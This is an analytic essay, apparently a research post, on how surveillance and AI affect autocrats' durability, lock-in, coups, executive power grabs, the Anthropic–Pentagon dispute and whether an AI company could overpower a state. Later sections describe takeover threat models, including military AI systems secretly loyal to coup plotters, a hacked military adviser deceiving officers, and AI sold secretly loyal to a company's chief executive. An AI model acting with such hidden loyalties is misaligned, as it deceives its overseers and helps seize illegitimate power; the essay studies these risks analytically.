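Regimes that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and political killings. Frantz and colleagues think surveillance helps rulers choose whom to attack. Egypt's government, for example, hacked dissidents' phones and used what it found to help arrest at least 33 opposition figures. The researchers saw no sign that violence led to later digital repression, but a ruler who feels threatened may increase both at once. Dragu and Lupu, in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, suggest that technology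 could reduce violence in the long run by preventing the mass protests that rulers usually meet with force. Both could be right if new surveillance software leads to more arrests at first and fewer uprisings later.

The results for survival are much weaker. Forty-one regimes in the sample collapsed, a risk of about 3.8 percent a year. This excludes regimes that foreign armies overthrew, such as Saddam Hussein's. When the researchers compared regimes with each other, those that scored one unit higher had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That is a large difference, but it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. They then compared each regime with itself over time and found that its risk hardly changed when it repressed more.

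With only 41 collapses, a real effect could easily go undetected. An annual risk of 3.8 percent and 41 collapses imply about 1,080 years of rule. Suppose half of those years had a score one unit higher than the other half. A difference in annual risk of 1.3 percentage points would then mean about 17 collapses in one half and 24 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that size.

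### The stronger claim in Foreign Affairs

A month earlier, the same three researchers, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, had described their work much more confidently. Their *Foreign Affairs* article, *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, said that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than both earlier dictatorships and their less technologically skilled contemporaries. The abstract of the research paper calls the link between digital repression and durability relatively small and statistically insignificant.

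The article relies on two simple comparisons. The typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, the 37 that collapsed between 2000 and 2017 had lower average digital repression scores than the survivors.

Both comparisons have other plausible explanations. Military regimes, which tend to be short-lived, made up a much smaller share of autocracies after the Cold War, and this would have raised the average lifespan even without the internet. North Korea, Saudi Arabia and China were among the eight highest scorers, but their regimes were already at least half a century old in 2000. Some regimes also don't fit the pattern. Ben Ali's Tunisia had the third-highest score and fell in 2011, while Mozambique's ruling party, in power since 1975, had one of the lowest scores.

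The effect on protest is also too small to explain a large gain in durability. A drop in the chance of protest from 58 to 53 percent is a relative reduction of about 9 percent. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, ten through protests and 19 through elections, many of which followed protests. Even if all 29 of these collapses had been 9 percent less likely, the yearly risk of collapse would have dropped only from 3.8 to about 3.6 percent. To reduce the risk by 1.3 points, digital repression would have to prevent the most dangerous protests or protect rulers in some other way, for example against insiders.

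### Threatened regimes repress more

Rulers repress partly because they are in danger, which can hide how much repression helps them survive. For example, local governments in China bought more face recognition after unrest. Dragu and Lupu argue, using game theory, that rulers invest in prevention based on what they expect their opponents to do, while opponents act on what they expect the ruler to do. A simple correlation between repression and survival therefore mixes the effect of repression with the effect of the threat that prompted it.

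Suppose digital repression halves any regime's risk of collapse. Without it, 100 calm regimes would each have a yearly risk of 2 percent, and 100 threatened regimes would each have a risk of 6 percent. Twenty of the calm regimes and 80 of the threatened ones use digital repression. On average, 2.6 of the 100 regimes that use it would collapse in a year, compared with 2.8 of the 100 that don't. A researcher who couldn't tell which regimes were under threat would see almost no benefit from a tool that cut the risk in half.

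The bias can also run the other way, because rich and well-organised states can afford better tools and may last longer anyway. Frantz and colleagues allowed for income and technical ability, but no dataset records how threatened a ruler feels. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether digital repression prolongs regimes. Schlumberger and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2023, called studies like this one important but wanted more comparative research.

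More recent figures measure how much governments repress but not what they gain from it. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score on a worldwide measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. Scores rose in China, Russia and Myanmar, and also in countries that had repressed little before, such as the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi consider the spread of AI a big factor, which is plausible, but the scores don't show how much of the rise is due to AI rather than ordinary censorship and shutdowns. They also don't show that rulers are safer, because rulers may be repressing more in response to new threats. The number of countries above the mean is especially hard to interpret because, if it uses each year's own mean, it could rise even when total repression fell.

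### Hungary's election of 2026

Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary in April 2026 is a more direct test of whether control of the media can keep an elected leader in office. Orbán had loyal state media and used AI-made propaganda in the campaign. The result ended his sixteen years in power, according to Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by the campaign network D-Hub, reports that his party's share of the vote fell from 54 percent in 2022 to 36.7 percent. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3 percent.

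D-Hub attributes the result mainly to local organising. Magyar, a former supporter of Orbán's party, visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups worked for his campaign. Turnout reached 79 percent. His campaign made little use of AI, though it turned some of Orbán's AI propaganda into jokes. D-Hub promotes this kind of organising, so it has a reason to credit organising for the result. Feldstein and Joshi also mention the exposure of corruption and new channels of communication outside the state-controlled media.

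Media control and AI propaganda were therefore not enough to keep Orbán in power, at least while his opponents could campaign and the votes still decided who governed. Since voters could remove him, Hungary was not strictly an autocracy, and the election is weak evidence about countries where a ruler can jail the main challenger or cancel the vote. It is also a single case, and media control may have helped Orbán stay in office for sixteen years before it failed.

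Some of the arrangements that had protected Orbán then helped his successor, Magyar. Hungary's electoral rules favour the largest party, so 55.3 percent of the vote gave Magyar's Tisza party 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) reports that Magyar spent his first 100 days using the tools of Orbán's system to dismantle it, and forced out loyalists including the president. *«Schluss mit Propaganda»* (Lercher, 2026) reports that the new government ordered state broadcasters to suspend their news programmes. Rules that concentrate power can make a leader harder to remove, but they give him little protection once he loses. D-Hub asks whether Tisza will now reform these rules or keep the advantage for itself.

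### How low the risk must be for a regime to last

Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that a regime's chance of ending in any year is close to zero. How close it must be depends on how long the regime is supposed to last. If the risk of collapse is the same number *r* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Risk of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
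|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | effectively zero |
| 3.8% | 2% | effectively zero |
| 2.5% | 8% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Halving a 5 percent annual risk of falling makes a regime about thirteen times as likely to last a century, but it will still probably fall within a few decades. The same is true if the most favourable estimate by Frantz and colleagues is taken at face value. Subtracting 1.3 points from the average annual risk of 3.8 percent leaves 2.5 percent, which gives a regime an 8 percent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual risk about 250 times lower than 2.5 percent.

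But averages can make long-lived regimes look rarer than they are. Suppose half of all regimes have a yearly risk of 9 percent and the other half 1 percent. The average is 5 percent, but about 18 percent of the regimes would last a century, nearly all of them from the safer half. In the data that Frantz and colleagues used, Oman's regime dates to 1741. This shows that a regime can last for centuries without digital tools or AI, though one surviving monarchy doesn't prove that anyone can build such a regime on purpose.

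### Succession and foreign rivals

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime, one that tries to remake how people think and behave, could last indefinitely. His examples are Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. None lasted very long, and Caplan suspects this was partly luck. Military defeat ended Nazi rule. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and were very secure even while millions of people starved. Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

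Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this from future leaders by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then fall behind its rivals, which might eventually become strong enough to overthrow it. A world government, or a world divided among a few totalitarian states, would remove this dilemma. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

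Only a few historical cases can inform the argument about succession. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He is also explaining the end of totalitarianism, which a regime can survive. Deng Xiaoping relaxed control after Mao's death, and the Communist Party still governs China fifty years later. A successor who abandons the founder's aims may therefore save the regime. Iran's regime kept power in 2026 even after airstrikes killed its supreme leader.

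Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid. The danger to the regime came from secret sceptics within the party, and Caplan worried more about brain scans that could find them and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. His doubts are persuasive about street cameras but less so about AI that reads officials' messages for decades, which might identify a future Gorbachev long before he could lead the party.

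*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Ageing matters much more to secure rulers than to average ones, so this estimate need not contradict Caplan. A ruler with a 10 percent yearly risk of overthrow and a 3 percent yearly risk of death will last about 8 years on average, or 10 without the risk of death. If his risk of overthrow is only 1 percent, he will last about 25 years, or 100 without the risk of death. The more AI protected a ruler from rivals, the more he would gain from medicine that stopped ageing, or from a successor certain to share his aims.

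Foreign rivals would still threaten a ruler who had perfect control at home. If one regime in 500 fell to a foreign power each year and none fell for any other reason, a regime would have only about a 14 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Foreign conquest has ended many regimes, including the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when the Spanish defeated it. No world government has ever existed, so nobody can observe how long a regime lasts without foreign rivals.

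### Goals preserved in AI

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make much longer-lasting institutions possible. They mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. If the countries with most of the world's wealth and weapons jointly created such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the researchers think it could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue only that this is feasible and largely leave open how likely it is.

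Their argument starts with the causes of past instability. A dominant institution would have no foreign rivals. AI doesn't age, and AI staff loyal to the institution would not join a coup. New technology has also changed what people value, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism. But an institution that was already dominant could prevent the resulting movements from becoming powerful. The record of soldiers and officials who abandoned their rulers supports the point about human staff, but it can't show whether AI staff would stay loyal.

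Storing a text isn't enough to preserve a goal, because later generations have to interpret it. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and raised monuments meant to last forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could instead store an entire AI system that understood the goal and could apply it to new situations.

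Computers can preserve such a system almost perfectly by comparing copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in the same place, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 3 in a million. More copies would reduce that chance further, and keeping them in different parts of the world would protect them from local disasters. But this protects only against damage, so if the original system does not reflect what its founders intended, every copy will have the same flaw.

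An AI system also has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a fresh copy of the original for important decisions, or letting many copies with different experiences vote on them. In the extreme case, the institution could stop all research that might lead its AI to question the goal. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every source of drift, and that nobody yet knows how to give AI reliable goals. They expect the problem to be solvable because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods. The history of autocracy is almost no help in judging this engineering argument.

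History is more relevant to how such an institution might begin. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers would not need to make it permanent at once, because they could first make it stable for a few decades and use that time to further reduce the risk of collapse. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if AI greatly speeds up technological progress, many new ways to make a regime last could arrive in quick succession.

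A regime may never collapse if its risk of collapse falls steadily. Suppose the risk is 5 percent in the first year, and every year it is a tenth lower than the year before. The regime then has about a 60 percent chance of never collapsing. Frantz and colleagues looked for a small version of this process by comparing regimes with themselves over time, to see whether they became less likely to collapse as they added more digital control. They found no clear sign of it, but their data cover only 17 years, and none of the regimes had advanced AI.

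## Seizing power compared with keeping it

Nearly all the evidence on digital repression comes from governments that already had power. The concentration-of-power threat model also concerns military officers, elected leaders with limited powers and the heads of AI companies, who would have to gain that kind of power before they could entrench it.

Tools that help a ruler keep power may not help anyone seize it. A government can put cameras in the streets, order phone companies to hand over records and send police to a suspect's home, but a colonel planning a coup cannot do any of this openly. Better surveillance also makes the government more likely to catch him. If surveillance keeps rulers in office, it probably makes seizing power harder for outsiders like the colonel.

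Studying only rulers also hides how often attempts to seize power fail. Suppose 100 groups try to seize power, five succeed, and four of those five then rule for twenty years. The success rate among the five rulers is 80 percent, but only 4 percent of all attempts led to lasting rule. If AI let every group that seized power keep it for twenty years, the share of attempts that led to lasting rule would rise only to 5 percent. If AI instead doubled the chance of seizing power, and four in five groups still kept it, that share would rise to 8 percent. But more groups might try to seize power if they expected to keep it.

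### Officers and the appearance of success

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh analyses military coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Tom Davidson explains the theory in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers generally don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis most try to be on the winning side. Before a coup, even officers who hate the government defend it, because they expect everyone else to.

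Plotters therefore have to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They often seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, which is easier to believe than a claim that the whole country does. Occupying important buildings makes the announcement more credible, and so does every hour that nobody contradicts it. Plotters may also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. Each commander may stay silent because the others do.

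Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup loses four times as much as one who opposes a successful coup. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, his expected loss is 4(1 − *p*) if he joins and *p* if he opposes it. If he cares only about these losses, he will join when *p* is above 0.8, whatever he thinks of the plotters. So a tenth of an army can defeat a government that most of the army prefers, provided the majority don't know they are a majority.

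The same process can save a government. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez, and the country's top general announced that he had resigned. Word spread that Chávez denied resigning, and loyal units brought him back within two days.

AI could help plotters imitate a general's voice or send each officer a different false report. Davidson and colleagues' scenario of a hacked military adviser that tells all officers the coup has succeeded fits Singh's theory closely. But capturing a radio station is convincing partly because it takes troops, whereas anyone with a computer can make a fake video. Once officers expect forgeries, they may ignore the plotters' announcements, but they may also doubt a real appeal from the president. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan video-called a television channel to show that he was free and to urge people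 into the streets. Viewers might now wonder whether such a call was genuine.

An automated army would change coups more, because robots, unlike soldiers, have no wish to be on the winning side. Plotters would need to control the army's commands or its training, but perhaps not every machine. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction would favour whoever moved first, though developers might think it was the safe, neutral choice for a military AI.

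Officers also have to govern after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. He argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. This would help officers keep power more than it would help them take it.

### Elected leaders and the tools already in place

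An elected leader who wants unchecked power already lawfully commands the police, the army and the intelligence services. Davidson uses the term "executive coup" for such a leader removing the checks on his power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. He considers democracies more vulnerable to this than to military coups, and cites Venezuela and Hungary, although Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in 2026. An executive coup usually has no decisive moment, so opponents have more time to respond but may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

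AI could help such a leader outmanoeuvre opponents who had much weaker models, and it could also replace some of his supporters. Davidson points out that leaders now need an ideology or a plausible justification to persuade people to help them, and AI staff might carry out the same policies without one.

Governments in democracies have faced accusations of using digital tools against opponents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone hacked the phone of the Polish opposition politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's parliamentary campaign. The hacks used Pegasus, spyware whose Israeli maker says it sells only to governments. State television broadcast doctored versions of Brejza's messages. The leader of the governing party, Law and Justice, later confirmed that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied that the state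 had used it against the opposition. Law and Justice won the 2019 election and lost power after the next one, in 2023.

In 2022, the Greek opposition leader Nikos Androulakis revealed that someone had tried to infect his phone with Predator, another spyware program. The intelligence service had also tapped his phone. The government called the tap legal but wrong, denied using Predator, and won re-election in 2023. Neither case shows that spyware decided an election. Reading a rival's messages could still be a large advantage in a close contest, and AI could let a government read the messages of thousands of people without employing thousands of analysts.

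Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied whether the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices differ between political regimes. They compared six systems at ten stages, from the first idea to current use, using audits, procurement notices and investigative reporting. Two were Xinjiang's IJOP and the Moscow metro's face recognition payment system, Sfera. The others were Flock Safety's American network of number plate cameras, British police vans with face recognition, Amsterdam's welfare fraud program SlimmeCheck, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza.

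The researchers expected large differences between regimes but found overlapping features, such as merged databases, gaps in regulation and safeguards that users ignored. American police must record why they search Flock's data, but they often enter reasons too vague to audit. Israel's army says that analysts check whether Lavender's targets meet legal criteria. According to investigative reports, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of those would be mistakes at the system's reported error rate of 10 percent. A human who approves everything provides little of the protection that writers on refusal hope for, even before anyone automates the job.

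Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left features that prevent it for later research. Such a study would probably find something worrying in most police databases. The outcomes differed a great deal. Russian police used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests, whereas Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits found it biased. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, adds that information control and pre-emptive repression appeared mainly in the Chinese and Russian systems. The study by Sania and colleagues therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a would-be autocrat could find useful tools in a democracy than to the claim that the type of regime makes little difference.

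Americans are arguing about whether their government already has such tools. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agents preparing for protests against immigration raids by buying commercial data to link anonymous accounts to real people and having hundreds of AI personas join the protesters' private chat groups. Ball stresses that this is hypothetical but says that all the technology exists. When Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass collection of data in 2013, the agency could justify the programme only by pointing to one success, catching someone who had donated $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had far more data than it could analyse, and AI could do much of the analysis that it couldn't.

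One legal dispute is over whether the government needs a warrant for data it can buy. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy from a broker. Critics reply that the agencies are paying to avoid the warrant. Flock's network raises a similar problem. Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws on number plate data.

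Supporters of these tools answer that number plates are visible to everyone, that cameras help police find stolen cars and missing people, and that voters chose a government that promised to enforce immigration law. These are reasonable grounds for some surveillance, but they don't establish how long agencies should keep the data or who should check their searches. Ball's scenario would still need agents to make the arrests and courts to accept the charges. American surveillance could make an executive coup easier, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

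### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An elected leader might depend on private companies for the best AI, which could let those companies restrain him. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is some evidence of how strong that restraint is.

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use a defence production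 law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law covers a supplier who can limit what a product does, even with "noble intentions". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried that overly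 constrained models could shut down during military operations.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties warned in a brief that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018.

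There is a serious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, says that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect a "private veto over lawful operations" after its product has become part of military systems. The technology analyst Ben Thompson similarly argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, governments won't let private executives control its use, just as they wouldn't let a private company control nuclear weapons (summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson*, 2026).

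Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Nobody in Lin's case disputed that the Pentagon could switch, but the harder question was whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

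The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, a little over six months after Trump's order. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it did. One company's refusal therefore delayed the government, but didn't give it a lasting reason to accept the company's limits.

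Suppliers have a coordination problem much like that of Singh's officers. If every leading developer refused the same use, the government would have to accept the limit, force a company to comply or use a weaker model. But a company that refuses alone risks losing its contracts to the others. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The appeals ruling makes a joint refusal less likely, unless a higher court reverses it.

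The dispute is weaker evidence about a coup, because the Pentagon demanded lawful uses and nobody asked Claude to help overthrow the constitution. The prohibitions were also purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders could refuse them on the day of a coup, when six months would be too long to wait for a replacement. The appeals court understood that training gives a supplier influence, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Refusals built into a model would restrain a leader more than a contract does, but they would also give him a stronger reason to replace the supplier before a coup.

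### Could an AI company overpower a state?

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because the government had courts, money and other suppliers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra describes how the leading AI company could escape such punishment. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from other AI, as police need cars to chase criminals who have cars. Software companies would need it to fix flaws before attackers found them, and armies would need it to fight automated enemies.

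For now, governments can choose between companies whose models are only a few months apart. Cotra thinks this could change if AI greatly accelerates AI research. If AI made research nine times as fast, close to the pace in Davidson's estimate of three years' progress in four months, a three-month lead would amount to more than two years of progress at the normal speed. Rivals' models might then offer no protection against the leader's, so if Anthropic led, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

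The company could then sell the government AI that was secretly loyal to its chief executive. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons that threatened the US military. As safeguards, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would need to verify both. Compulsory sales would reduce the leading company's advantage, but they could also put dangerous models in more hands. Training models to obey the law would be little help if the company could secretly train another copy.

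No technology company has ever taken over a modern state. The nearest famous precedent is the East India Company, a trading company that conquered much of India and had an army of about 200,000 by the early nineteenth century. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and after many of them rebelled in 1857, the British government took over its territory. The company had a state's permission to raise an army, and it fought in a region whose governments were divided. Its conquests show that a company can take territory by force, but they don't show that a software company could secretly take over the country whose laws it must obey.

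An AI company is vulnerable until its models become powerful enough to defend it. Its data centres are large, stationary and dependent on electricity, and the police can arrest its managers. Steckler's doubts about a rogue AI capturing guarded military equipment also apply to a company. In Cotra's scenario, the company would avoid some of these obstacles if the government had already installed the company's AI throughout the army, but the company would have to hide its intentions until then.

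Speed matters even more if other countries can respond. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that past would-be conquerors, such as Napoleon, succeeded while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once those opponents formed coalitions. It argues that one company or government is much less likely to become dominant if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years. This is a strong objection to Cotra's scenario if progress is slow, but it supports her concern if progress is very fast.

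A company might also become dominant through economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* calls it "strikingly plausible" that a company would outgrow the rest of the world, though less likely than that a country would. The company would still need to stop governments from taxing, breaking up or seizing it. Wealth would help it resist them, but a state that still controlled an army could act before the company grew too large.

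### How the actors compare

| Actor | Claim to rule | Armed force | Access to AI models | Exposure to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat in office | Untested by free elections | Commands army and police | Buys or builds models, often weaker ones | Usually controls the courts |
| Elected leader | Won an election, with limited powers | Commands forces that may refuse illegal orders | Can buy models and put pressure on suppliers | Faces courts, legislators and voters |
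| Military officer | None | Commands some units | Has what the army provides | Risks prison or death if a coup fails |
| Head of an AI company | None | None | Has the best models first | Faces regulators, courts and possible seizure of the company |

Elected leaders face the fewest obstacles because they already have most of an autocrat's tools and can weaken the courts gradually, stopping or retreating if resistance grows. A military officer must risk everything at once. The head of an AI company starts furthest from political power but might gain the most from a sudden improvement in AI, because nobody else would have the new models yet.

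These people could also work together. A president could protect a company from regulators in return for models that obey him, or an officer could give its engineers access to military systems. Such an alliance would combine a right to command with exclusive access to AI, and the government and the company would restrain each other much less than they do now. In the Anthropic dispute, the two sides disagreed publicly, so judges and legislators could see what each wanted. If they had agreed in private, the public might not have known about the issue.
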